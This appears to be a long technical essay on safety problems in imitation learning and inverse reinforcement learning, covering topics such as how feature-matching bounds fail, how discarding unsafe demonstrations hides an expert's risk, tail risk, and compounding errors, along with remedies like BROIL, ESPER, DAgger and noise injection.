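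In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation, matching the demonstrator's features reproduced safe and dangerous driving about equally well. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and one feature recorded collisions. In the "nice" style, the driver never hit another car, and the apprentice was in a collision about 0.01 per cent of the time. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible and was in a collision 11.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for the apprentice. A person chose each final policy by inspecting the candidates the algorithm produced.

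The inferred weights were less reliable than the driving. In a fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, yet the inferred weight on collisions was slightly positive, which would mean the driver wanted to crash.

The bound does not hold if no suitable w exists. For example, suppose a road has a drop on both sides, and the only feature is the car's position across the road, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The expert always drives in the middle, at 0.5. The apprentice flips a coin at the start of each trip to decide whether to drive along the left edge or the right. Its average position is also 0.5, so its feature expectations match the expert's exactly (ε = 0), even though it is always at an edge. No weight on position can give 1 at both edges and 0 in the middle.

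Abbeel and Ng show that if the features capture the true reward only approximately, the guarantee loosens in proportion to the largest error. If the features capture hazards with an error of up to 0.1 in every state, the error can add up to 10 discounted steps over a long run with a discount factor of 0.99. This error can occur for both the expert and the apprentice, so the safety bound loosens by 20 discounted steps.

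### The numbers on the grid

Zhou and Li's features lie between 0 and 1, and their discount factor is 0.99. A feature's discounted total can therefore reach 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, while one visit to a cell changes it by at most 1. The grid has four features, so one visit changes the distance between two sets of feature expectations by at most 2, the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. That change is too small to detect with their tolerance of 10, even if the apprentice makes the visit in every run.

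It can also miss a much larger difference. The apprentice's risk was 58 percentage points higher than the expert's. If each extra unsafe run spent five steps in unsafe cells, the average total for any one feature would change by at most 2.9, and the distance across all four features by at most 5.8, which is still within the tolerance.

Zhou and Li do not report this explanation, which comes from a separate calculation. They list the settings for their three case studies, including the grid, but give no separate list for the introductory example that produced the 82.6 per cent figure. The calculation assumes that they used the same settings in that example. It shows that the stopping test could have accepted the unsafe policy, but a stricter test might also have accepted an unsafe policy.

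One reason is that the grid's features may not capture the hazard. A weighted sum of the four features would have to equal exactly 1 in every unsafe cell and 0 in all the others, which is unlikely across 64 cells. Even if such weights existed, they would probably be large, because the features change gradually with distance. If the features of an unsafe cell and a safe neighbour are only 0.2 apart, the weight vector w needs a length of at least 5 to give one cell 1 and the other 0. With a tolerance of 10, the bound would then allow 50 discounted steps in unsafe cells, out of a possible 100.

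Adding a feature that marks unsafe cells would solve this part of the problem, since w would have a length of 1. But a first unsafe visit within 64 steps adds at least 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53, to the discounted total. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 5 per cent when the expert never enters an unsafe cell would therefore still require a tolerance of about 0.026, 380 times smaller than the one Zhou and Li used.

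A smaller tolerance requires more demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many are enough:

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With four features, a tolerance of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 4,100 demonstrations, so 10,000 should have been more than enough. With a tolerance of 0.026, it gives roughly 600 million. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer might be enough in practice. The formula also assumes that the recordings are a random sample of the expert's runs, but Zhou and Li's recordings almost certainly were not.

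### A correct reward can still allow too much risk

Even if a learner recovered the true reward exactly and planned perfectly, it would still be unsafe on the grid, because the best policy for that reward is the expert's own, which carries a 24.6 per cent risk. That policy is optimal only in the sense that avoiding more danger would lose more reward than it saved.

Increasing the penalty for unsafe states would make the agent more careful, but a fixed penalty isn't the same as a limit on risk. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two routes while keeping its overall risk to 20 per cent or less. Route A has a value of 10 and a risk of 30 per cent, while route B has a value of 6 and a risk of 5 per cent. If the agent chooses at random before each trip, taking A 60 per cent of the time, its overall risk is 20 per cent and its average value is 8.4. No other mixture of the two routes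 has a higher average value within the limit.

Now replace the limit with a penalty c for entering an unsafe state. Route A scores 10 − 0.3c and route B scores 6 − 0.05c:

| Penalty | Best choice | Risk | Value before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16 | Always A | 30% | 10 |
| Exactly 16 | A and B tie at 5.2 | 5% to 30% | 6 to 10 |
| Above 16 | Always B | 5% | 6 |

Any penalty other than 16 makes the agent either break the limit or give up 2.4 points of value that it could have earned safely. At a penalty of exactly 16, the 60/40 mixture is optimal, but so is taking A every time.

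This can lead inverse reinforcement learning to produce an unsafe agent even when the expert is safe. If an expert stays within the limit by taking A on 60 per cent of trips, a penalty of 16 explains that behaviour perfectly. An agent that optimises the resulting reward could take A on every trip and have a risk of 30 per cent. Apprenticeship learning would do better if its features included crashes, because it would have to match the expert's average crash rate.

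One fair objection is that nobody should choose a dangerous route by flipping a coin. If the limit applies to each trip separately, B is the right choice, and any penalty above 16 selects it. But suppose there is a third route, C, with a value of 7.5 and a risk of 18 per cent. C is now the best single route within the limit, but no penalty selects it, because A scores higher than C at any penalty below about 20.8 and B scores higher than C at any penalty above about 11.5.

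A penalty that keeps the agent safe may also stop working when the rewards change. With only A and B available, a penalty of 20 keeps the agent on B. If the value of A then rises from 10 to 12, perhaps because the passenger is in a hurry, A scores 6 and B scores 5. The agent switches to A, which has a 30 per cent risk, even though the limit on risk has not changed.

An agent that has to respect a limit needs to be given that limit as well as the reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists planning under a constraint as a separate use of a learned reward, with the cost and its threshold as additional inputs. Some researchers try to infer such constraints from demonstrations instead.

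### Planning cautiously over many rewards

The main reply to reward ambiguity is to keep many candidate rewards and choose a policy that does acceptably under most of them. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, developed a method of this kind called BROIL. It starts with a sample of rewards, drawn according to how well each one explains the demonstrations. It then looks for the policy that maximises

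λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (average score under the worst candidates)

The average over the worst cases is called the conditional value at risk. With 2,000 candidate rewards and a 95 per cent level, it covers the 100 under which the policy does worst. The user sets λ, the weight on the overall average, between 0 and 1. At 1, the agent considers only the overall average, and at 0, only the worst cases.

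Brown and colleagues wanted a compromise between two existing approaches: planning for the average reward, which can lead to reckless behaviour, and planning for the single worst reward, which can make a robot avoid a patch of red flooring in case it is lava. Ignoring average performance altogether could also lead to a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

The first experiment used no demonstrations. A factory had to decide when to replace machine parts, and waiting was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. The best policy never replaced anything when λ was 1, but when λ was 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two before it. The more cautious policies had slightly worse average performance but did much better in the worst cases.

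Brown and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the problem of safe demonstrations. It used a small grid of white and red cells, with unknown costs for each colour and an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration ended at the exit and suggested that white was better than red, but it didn't show how much worse red was, or what to do in the top right, where the shortest way out crossed red cells.

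When the agent planned for the average reward, it took the shortcut. One cautious version of BROIL compared each policy with the demonstrator, who had visited only white cells, and avoided red completely when λ was low. Another cautious version used only the policy's own score and crossed one red cell even with λ at 0. Some of the candidate rewards penalized white cells heavily too, so a long detour was also risky. The method was working as intended, but it did not keep the agent off red entirely.

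Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two other methods. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL, which plans for the worst case, avoided red but was slow to leave because it tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals. BROIL scored better than either method, on average and in the worst cases. This isn't very strong evidence, because Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same 2,000 rewards BROIL had used for planning. BROIL finds the exact optimum of a blend of those two measures, so another method could hardly have beaten it on both.

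The original method was practical for problems with thousands of states, but sampling rewards usually required solving the planning problem repeatedly. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extended it to continuous states and unknown dynamics, and reported large improvements over other imitation methods when limited demonstrations left the reward very ambiguous.

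Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety. It guards against being wrong about the reward, but not against bad luck during a run. If every candidate reward were the grid's true reward, the worst cases would be identical to the average, and BROIL would maximise expected reward, as the expert did. BROIL's caution also depends on which rewards are candidates. If the features don't distinguish a cliff edge from an ordinary road, none of the 2,000 candidates can penalise the edge separately.

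Lazzati and Metelli take the worst-case approach further and calculate how much an agent could lose under the least favourable reward that fits the data. They call the lowest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given use. Calculating it at least gives a warning before anyone deploys the agent. If it is too high, better planning cannot reduce it, and the only options are to collect more information about the reward or accept a weaker guarantee.

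## How successful demonstrations hide the expert's own risk

The expert on Zhou and Li's grid had a 24.6 per cent risk of entering an unsafe cell, but none of its 10,000 demonstrations entered one. This can't be luck, because if each run has a 75.4 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of even 100 safe runs in a row is 0.754¹⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10 trillion. Somebody must have kept the safe runs and left out the rest, which is known as selection on success. Getting 10,000 safe runs would have taken about 13,300 attempts, about 3,300 of them unsafe.

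This is an inference from the published numbers, and it could be wrong because the 24.6 per cent figure covers 64 steps, while the recordings may have stopped earlier, when the agent reached the goal. Even then, 10,000 safe runs would be likely without selection only if almost all of the risk came after that point.

### What filtering does to the recorded actions

Discarding unsafe runs can change how often each action appears in the data. Let π(a|s) be how often the expert takes action a in state s. The chance that the expert takes a and then stays safe for the rest of the run is π(a|s) × P(safe|s, a). Dividing this by the overall chance of staying safe from s gives the share of a in the runs that remain:

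P(a|s, safe) = π(a|s) × P(safe|s, a) / P(safe|s)

Filtering therefore makes an action more common in a given state if it is safer than the expert's average there, and less common if it is riskier.

If the expert always does the same thing in a given state, π(a|s) is 1, and the two safety probabilities are equal and cancel. Zhou and Li consider only policies of this kind, so removing the unsafe runs did not change the expert's action in any recorded state. A perfect clone of the expert would therefore have the full 24.6 per cent risk, even though its training data contained no unsafe runs.

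Filtering out unsafe runs helps if the expert's actions vary, but often only slightly. Suppose a driver stuck behind a lorry overtakes on a blind bend half the time, with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, and otherwise waits safely. In the safe runs, the share of overtaking is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.95, or 47.4 per cent. An agent that copies those runs has a 4.7 per cent risk of crashing, compared with the driver's 5 per cent. If overtaking causes a crash only once in 1,000 times, filtering reduces the share of overtaking by less than 0.03 percentage points. Filtering changes the behaviour less as the harm becomes rarer, but it still removes every crash from the record.

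Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studied this formula in general, with "success" in place of "safe". He proved that exact imitation of the successful runs never lowers the success rate, and that the improvement depends on how much the chance of success varies between the actions the expert takes. In one example, an agent picks at random between an option that succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 50.5 per cent of the time. Imitating only the successful runs raises the agent's success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, 1 per cent of the possible gain. Repeating the process would help more, but each round needs new runs from the new policy, including new failures.

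Russo's result means that filtering demonstrations for safety doesn't by itself make a perfect clone riskier than the expert, but filtering for something else can. Suppose a driver speeds on half of all trips and arrives on time on 95 per cent of those, but on only 70 per cent of the others. If the collector keeps only the punctual trips, the share that involve speeding rises to 58 per cent.

Filtering also makes the environment look safer than it is. An agent walking beside an unsafe cell on the grid will sometimes slip into it, but it never does in the filtered runs. A learner that estimated the transition probabilities from those runs would estimate the chance of slipping as zero. Zhou and Li gave their algorithm the true probabilities on the grid, so it didn't have this problem, but a robot that has to estimate them from recordings might.

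### How much risk a set of safe runs can rule out

Safe runs are good evidence about risk if nobody has selected them. If the risk per run is p, the chance that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest risk still reasonably compatible with the data, which is about 3/n for large n. With 2,000 safe runs, this 95 per cent upper limit is 0.15 per cent. With 10,000, it is 0.03 per cent, about 1/800 of the grid expert's true risk.

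The calculation fails on the grid because it assumes that an unsafe run would have appeared in the data. A collector who discards every unsafe run will end up with 10,000 safe ones whether the expert's risk is 0.01 per cent or 90 per cent, so nobody can estimate that risk from the recordings alone. If the collector had also reported discarding about 3,300 runs out of 13,300, anyone could have estimated the risk to within a percentage point.

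Zhou and Li used 2,000 safe demonstrations for each of their other two tasks, where the expert's risk is unknown. If the cart-pole demonstrations were an unselected sample, the expert's risk on that task was probably below 0.15 per cent, and nearly all of the apprentice's 49.1 per cent risk did not come from the expert. If someone kept only the safe runs, the expert could have been almost as dangerous as the apprentice.

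The 3/n rule also requires the runs to be independent and the conditions to stay the same, so two thousand safe trips on dry roads give no upper bound on the risk of driving in snow.

Selection is still normal practice, often for good reasons. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, generated 500 candidate runs for each training task, had people screen them, and kept 19,664 safe demonstrations in total. This is a sensible way to build a safe dataset, but the 3/n rule would be meaningless here because the demonstrations were selected for being safe.

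A large set of safe demonstrations doesn't guarantee a safe agent either. *CarryOn* (2026) tested a robot policy trained on those 19,664 demonstrations and found at least one safety violation in 52.6 per cent of 900 episodes. A third of the episodes came from a difficulty level deliberately left out of the training data. Even if all of those episodes had violations, about 29 per cent of the others did too. People had screened the demonstrations, so the violations probably came more from poor copying or generalisation than from risk hidden in the data.

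### Learning from lucky outcomes

A related problem affects methods that learn from high-scoring runs. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the next action in a recording from the state and the reward the run went on to earn. The user then specifies a high reward, and the model takes the actions that usually preceded such a reward in the recordings. The same filtering formula applies, with "earned this reward" in place of "safe".

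Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, used a simple gambling problem to show how this can go wrong. An agent chooses once among three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles sometimes pays 1 too, but its average payoff is −2.5. The training data come from an agent that chooses at random.

A third of the runs that earned exactly 1 came from this gamble, and two thirds came from the sure payment. An agent that imitates those runs therefore gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, when it could have earned 1 every time by taking the sure payment. More data does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

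This result is consistent with Russo's proof. The published shares imply that the gamble returns 1 in half of runs and loses 6 on average in the rest. Choosing at random gets a return of exactly 1 in half of all runs, while the imitator does so in 83 per cent, so the imitator did get better at what the filter selected for, but the filter did not account for how bad the other outcomes were. A safety filter that labels a scratched bumper and a fatal crash equally "unsafe" would have the same weakness.

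Paster and colleagues prove that agents trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if chance doesn't affect whether a given sequence of actions reaches it. In an environment without randomness, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again, and they point out that most standard benchmarks at the time had little or no randomness. Driving has much more. Russo writes that an imitator copies the actions in successful runs but "cannot re-create the luck".

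Their remedy, called ESPER, replaces each run's actual reward with the average reward of similar runs:

1. A neural network sorts the runs into groups. Training pushes it towards groups that help predict the agent's actions but don't help predict how the environment will respond.
2. A second model estimates the average reward in each group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average, instead of the run's own reward.

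In the gambling problem, the runs could be grouped by action. The bad gamble would then have a value of −2.5 even in the runs where it paid off.

ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0 on this problem, while Decision Transformer scored −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and Decision Transformer 0.57, and Decision Transformer did no better with all of the recordings than with 5 per cent of them. ESPER also did better at Connect Four, scoring 0.99, but it's unclear by how much, because Paster and colleagues give the other method's best score as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table.

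ESPER can't detect risk once someone has filtered the unsafe runs out of the data. It learns that a gamble is bad by averaging the wins with the losses, so if every recorded run is safe, every group of runs has a perfect safety record.

Later theoretical work has found other limits. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) explains why these methods can't "stitch", or combine the good parts of different runs into something better than any of them. *Learning from Failures* (2026) identifies conditions under which contrasting successes with failures is strictly better than imitating successes alone. It also gives counterexamples in which a guarantee for single choices doesn't extend to a sequence of them.

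### Rare, very costly runs

Tail risk is the risk of rare runs that go extremely badly. Conditional value at risk is one way to measure it. Brown and colleagues applied this measure to candidate rewards. For runs, its value at the 90 per cent level is the average cost of the worst tenth.

Santara used this measure to compare experts and imitators on five simulated control tasks. The experts were existing policies trained by reinforcement learning. The ordinary imitators used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), and the risk-averse ones used RAIL, which adds a penalty for the worst runs. This table converts costs to scores, so higher is better.

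| Task | Score the expert reached in 90% of runs | Expert's worst tenth, average | GAIL's worst tenth, average | RAIL's worst tenth, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.9 | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 3,755 | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,432 | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 5,403 | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 9,840 | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

The ordinary imitator had worse tail risk than the expert on every task except Walker. Some of the experts also had serious tail risk. The Walker expert scored at least 5,403 in nine runs out of ten, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged less than half that. The Hopper and Humanoid experts had a similar drop. In all three tasks, the simulated body can fall over and end the run early, which probably caused the low scores.

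The learner could easily miss the expert's risk of falling even if nobody had selected the demonstrations for success. It got only 25 demonstrations of Walker. If the expert fell in 4 per cent of its runs, there would be a 36 per cent chance that none of the 25 included a fall.

RAIL had lower tail risk than GAIL on all five tasks and lower tail risk than the expert on three, so an imitator doesn't have to repeat the expert's worst runs. But RAIL learned this by practising in the simulator and having bad runs there, which would be a problem on a real road. The figures are also rough, because they rest on the worst tenth of 50 runs, or about five runs.

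*RAIL* tries to reduce tail risk whatever the expert's attitude to risk. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) instead aims for a policy whose tail risk is no worse than the expert's, and argues that ordinary imitation can't ensure this. If only successful demonstrations were kept, the expert would look safer than it was, and the learner would be aiming for a stricter standard than the expert met. That might make the agent safer, but the standard might also be impossible to meet.

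### Unsafe acts in successful recordings

Unsafe runs can be missing from the data, but they can also be present and labelled as successes, because most robot datasets record only whether the robot completed the task. *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that opens too early and drops an object, which happens to land in the right place.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with trained robot policies, most of which had learned by imitation. They counted a run as unsafe if, for example, the robot hit furniture with more than 200 newtons of force or moved a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres. In a set of tabletop tasks, the fifteen policies with success rates above 90 per cent were still unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs broke at least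 one rule, depending on the policy.

Across 18,000 runs, 58 per cent of failures were unsafe, compared with 22 per cent of successes. Keeping only the successful runs would have made the data safer on average. But there were far more successes than failures, so about two thirds of the unsafe runs would have remained.

Policies produced these runs, so they don't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from the human demonstrations. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. The human demonstrators may have broken it too, or the rule may be too strict for that task. Kim and colleagues found that simulator safety measurements disagreed substantially with human annotators' judgments, so the exact percentages depend on which method is used.

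Direct measurements of unsafe acts in human demonstrations are hard to find. *SafeCasa* uses existing human demonstrations as its examples of safe success and creates most of its unsafe runs by altering those demonstrations. According to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), no known robot manipulation dataset has enough information to label individual moments reliably as safe or unsafe. AI models can't yet check old recordings reliably either. The best model Kim and colleagues tested judged 74.7 per cent of a policy's runs correctly, while calling every run safe would have scored 66.7 per cent.

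*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the demonstrators. People controlled a simulated robot in household tasks, with or without a live display of the damage to each object. The display could show damage outside the camera's view, such as a wine bottle falling behind the furniture. Balaji and colleagues report that the display led to significantly safer demonstrations in several tasks, which suggests that people had been causing damage without noticing it or without caring enough to avoid it.

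They then tested two of the resulting policies on a real robot, in 20 trials each. A policy trained on demonstrations made without the display behaved unsafely in 75 per cent of trials, compared with 15 per cent for a policy trained on all the demonstrations except those that caused damage. The two policies completed the task about equally often.

Filtering may have worked so well here because the demonstrators made different choices, and those choices largely determined the damage. When putting a cereal box on a shelf, for instance, a robot could push it towards fragile objects or place it on the other side. By contrast, a driver who overtakes on every blind bend takes the same risk each time and usually doesn't crash. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the safer policy also learned from demonstrations made with the display.

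Some scoring rules for driving software treat the human driver's behaviour as the standard. According to *AutoDrive-P³* (2026), the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark can waive a penalty if the human driver also committed a violation. The waiver is meant to avoid false alarms, which is reasonable if the human crossed a lane marking to get around a parked van. But it also removes the penalty when the software copies a human's bad habit.

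## How small copying errors lead to states no demonstration covers

A perfect copy of an expert would be as safe as the expert, but real copies make mistakes. A mistake can move the agent into a state that the expert never visited. The demonstrations don't show what to do there, so the agent is more likely to make further mistakes, and each one can take it further from the states they cover. Researchers call this compounding error.

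### One error in a thousand steps

Suppose a clone chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, measured in the states that the expert visits. Now imagine the clone and the expert starting from the same place with the same luck. Until they first disagree, they are in the same states, so the clone's error rate is still ε. Over T steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is therefore at most Tε. If they never disagree, the clone's run is identical to the expert's. This gives

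risk of the clone ≤ risk of the expert + Tε

On Zhou and Li's grid, the expert has a 24.6 per cent risk over 64 steps. A clone with an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step would add at most 6.4 percentage points, raising the total to no more than 31.0 per cent. If the error rate is measured only on the expert's safe runs, the limit is 29.4 per cent, because errors can add risk only in the 75.4 per cent of runs where the expert stays safe.

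By the same reasoning, Zhou and Li's apprentice, which had a risk of 82.6 per cent, must have disagreed with the expert in at least 0.9 per cent of steps. The bound therefore does not rule out an agent that agrees with the expert in 99 per cent of steps and is just as dangerous.

The bound treats every disagreement as if it led to an unsafe state, which is usually but not always too pessimistic. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard example called CLIFF, in which a single wrong action puts the agent in a state it can never leave. A clone that errs once in 1,000 steps would enter that state in 6.2 per cent of 64-step runs, almost as often as the bound allows.

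Longer runs require much lower error rates. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. The bound guarantees that copying errors add no more than 1 per cent to the risk of an hour's drive only if the error rate is below one in 3.6 million.

### Why some results contain T squared

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on total cost that grows with the square of the run length, T. Each step has a cost of at most 1, so a mistake at the first step can add as much as T to the total, a mistake at the second step T − 1, and so on. The expected total is at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is a little over half of T²ε. If a run becomes twice as long, the bound on risk doubles, but the bound on total cost roughly quadruples.

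Risk grows more slowly because a run can only become unsafe once. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) covers a similar case in an appendix, where the only penalty is a 0 or 1 at the end of the run, and Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound becomes Tε. The squared bound still matters for safety if harm keeps accumulating, as when a robot scrapes along a wall until somebody stops it.

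Ross and Bagnell also constructed a decision problem in which a learner that departs from the expert with probability ε loses on the order of T²ε. A closely related example from 2011, which Swamy and colleagues call LOOP, shows how this can happen. The goal is to spend as much time as possible in one state, but the learner can slip into another state where it has seen no demonstrations and then keep choosing wrongly for the rest of the run. In CLIFF, by contrast, a single wrong action causes all the damage.

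These results assume a given error rate for the learner and don't establish how many demonstrations it takes to reach that rate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that on Ross and Bagnell's example, behaviour cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

### When run length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach the more favourable conclusion that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations needed to match an expert does not depend on the length of the runs.

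A simple case shows why. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The learner has a list of N policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks any policy that agrees with every action in n recorded runs. If a policy would disagree with the expert at some point in more than a fraction p of runs, its chance of passing this test is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the policy that the learner picks disagrees with the expert in at most this fraction of runs:

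p = log(N/0.05)/n

T does not appear because the calculation counts runs that contain an error instead of counting errors per step.

On Zhou and Li's grid, an agent with five possible actions in each of 64 cells has 5⁶⁴ possible policies. With 10,000 demonstrations, p is about 1.1 per cent, so a clone that agreed with all of them would have a risk of at most 25.7 per cent, provided that the recordings cover all 64 steps. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that the demonstrations contained enough information to copy the expert closely, even though apprenticeship learning used them to produce an agent with a risk of 82.6 per cent.

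Foster and colleagues prove a more general version for learners that minimise the log-loss, which is also the usual way to train language models. The log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action, so it becomes very large when that probability is close to zero. The difference in total reward between expert and learner is at most the chance of any deviation during a run multiplied by the range of possible total rewards, which is 1 for risk.

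The guarantee holds only if the learner's list of policies includes the expert's, the agent acts in the same environment as the expert, and the number of policies does not grow with the length of the run. If the learner needed a separate rule for every time step, longer runs would again require more demonstrations. The guarantee also improves more slowly with additional data when experts vary their actions.

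### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value, so a clone almost never matches the expert's exactly. It might turn the wheel by 2.31 degrees when the expert turned it by 2.30. If every mismatch counts as an error, the clone errs at nearly every step, which makes ε close to 1 and the bounds above useless. The outcome depends instead on whether small differences fade or grow.

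Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, looked at systems where they ought to fade. In a stable system, the effect of a disturbance shrinks exponentially, as when a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Their main theorem concerns systems that are stable when left alone and also stable under the expert's control, with an expert who acts smoothly and predictably. Even then, there are cases in which the imitator's error when it runs is at least proportional to

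1.05ᵀ × (the error achievable on the expert's states)

until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The first factor is about 23 for 64 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The theorem applies to what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple policies, whose actions depend only on the current state, vary smoothly with it, and include either no randomness or the same amount in every state. It holds however the policy is trained, including by behaviour cloning or inverse reinforcement learning, as long as the learner can't practise in the environment.

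The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. The state consists of two numbers, x and y, which the expert wants to keep at zero, and the action consists of two numbers, u and v. With one parameter of the construction set to 0.5, the systems are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.875x + 0.75y + u |
| Next y | −0.75x + v | v |
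| Expert's u | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.875x − 0.75y |
| Expert's v | 0.75x | 0 |

Suppose x is zero throughout the demonstrations. Both experts then choose u = −0.75y and v = 0, so the learner can't distinguish the two systems. It can copy the response to y, but the demonstrations don't show how to respond to x. If it chooses u = ax − 0.75y, each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a in System A and by a − 0.875 in System B. The right choice for A is a = −1.5, but in B this makes x more than twice as large at every step. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, still makes x about 19 per cent larger at every step in both systems. Over 64 steps, an error of a millimetre would grow to about 60 metres.

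Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not match the demonstrations. In System A, the 0.75y term helps keep x under control, and copying the expert's response to y cancels that term.

This matters only if the learner has some initial error in x. In the full construction, some runs start in a separate region, where the expert brings x to exactly zero with one action. The learner can't reproduce that action exactly, so it ends up with a small error in x. The demonstrations don't show how to correct this error because the expert never makes it.

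This is a worst case built for a proof, and a learner that knew how the system worked could avoid the problem. More complicated policies can avoid it too, for instance by trying one correction on odd steps and the opposite on even steps. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth of the error in the worst case, where the error can double at every step.

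They also trained several kinds of policy on a system built for the main proof. As ordinary behaviour cloning continued, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when running the system rose. Someone who checked only the held-out error would have thought the policy was improving. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies, because the system settled by itself.

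Widely spread data remove the problem. If the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's states vary smoothly in every direction around the usual path, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the length of the run. In the example above, a few demonstrations with nonzero x would have been enough to identify the system. Skilled experts tend not to provide such data, so whoever collects the demonstrations has to arrange for it.

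### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, collects the missing data by letting the learner make its own mistakes:

1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

Its benefit depends on how easily the expert could recover from a mistake. Suppose a single wrong action raises the risk by at most μ if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs with probability ε in the states that it visits itself, then

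risk of the learner ≤ risk of the expert + μTε

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, 64 steps and a μ of 5 per cent, the added risk is at most 0.32 percentage points instead of 6.4. Swamy and colleagues give a similar bound for total reward, and their bound depends on roughly how many steps the expert needs to recover. At the edge of a cliff, μ is close to 1, so DAgger's bound is no better than the one for ordinary cloning.

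Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the extra questions help. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, asking the expert cannot reduce the number of runs needed below what cloning with the log-loss requires. In specific cases, though, it can help a lot. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) constructs a task with some ideal states and some states from which the agent can recover. To get within half of the maximum loss at least half the time, cloning needs a number of demonstrations on the order of the run length multiplied by the number of recoverable states. For runs of 100 steps with 50 such states, that is on the order of 5,000. A method that starts with some demonstrations and then asks about individual states can match the expert with much less input from the expert.

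DAgger needs an expert available during training. It also has to let a partly trained agent act, which is fine in a simulator but dangerous on a road. The expert's answers may also be unreliable, since it is hard to judge from a recording how sharply one would have turned the wheel. Simchowitz and colleagues list how to get experts to supply good actions for poor states as an open question.

Another way to avoid the squared growth in error is to let the learner practise without the expert, as generative adversarial imitation learning does. Swamy and colleagues show that this helps because comparing the learner's whole runs with the expert's reveals both a mistake and the states it leads to. But the learner still has to make those mistakes during practice, either in a simulator or in the real world.

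### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

The expert can also provide recovery data in advance. While the expert is in control, a program adds a small random disturbance to each action before carrying it out. The disturbances push the system off its usual path, and the expert's next actions show how to bring it back. An earlier method, DART, adapts the disturbances to the learner's errors over several rounds.

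Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that a single round with plain random noise can be enough. Two details matter:

- **The recording contains the action the expert intended**, not the disturbed one that the machine carried out. Otherwise the learner copies the noise.
- **Some runs have no noise.** Noise changes the average path, so a learner trained only on disturbed runs may not learn exactly what to do on the normal one.

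When half the training runs have noise added to the expert's actions, the squared error during a run is provably at most proportional to the run length times the squared error on the training data, so it no longer grows exponentially, even if the system is unstable without control. The noise works because the learner's copying errors also enter the system through its actions. Noisy runs therefore tend to contain the same kinds of deviation that the learner will produce later, with the most data in the directions where errors grow fastest.

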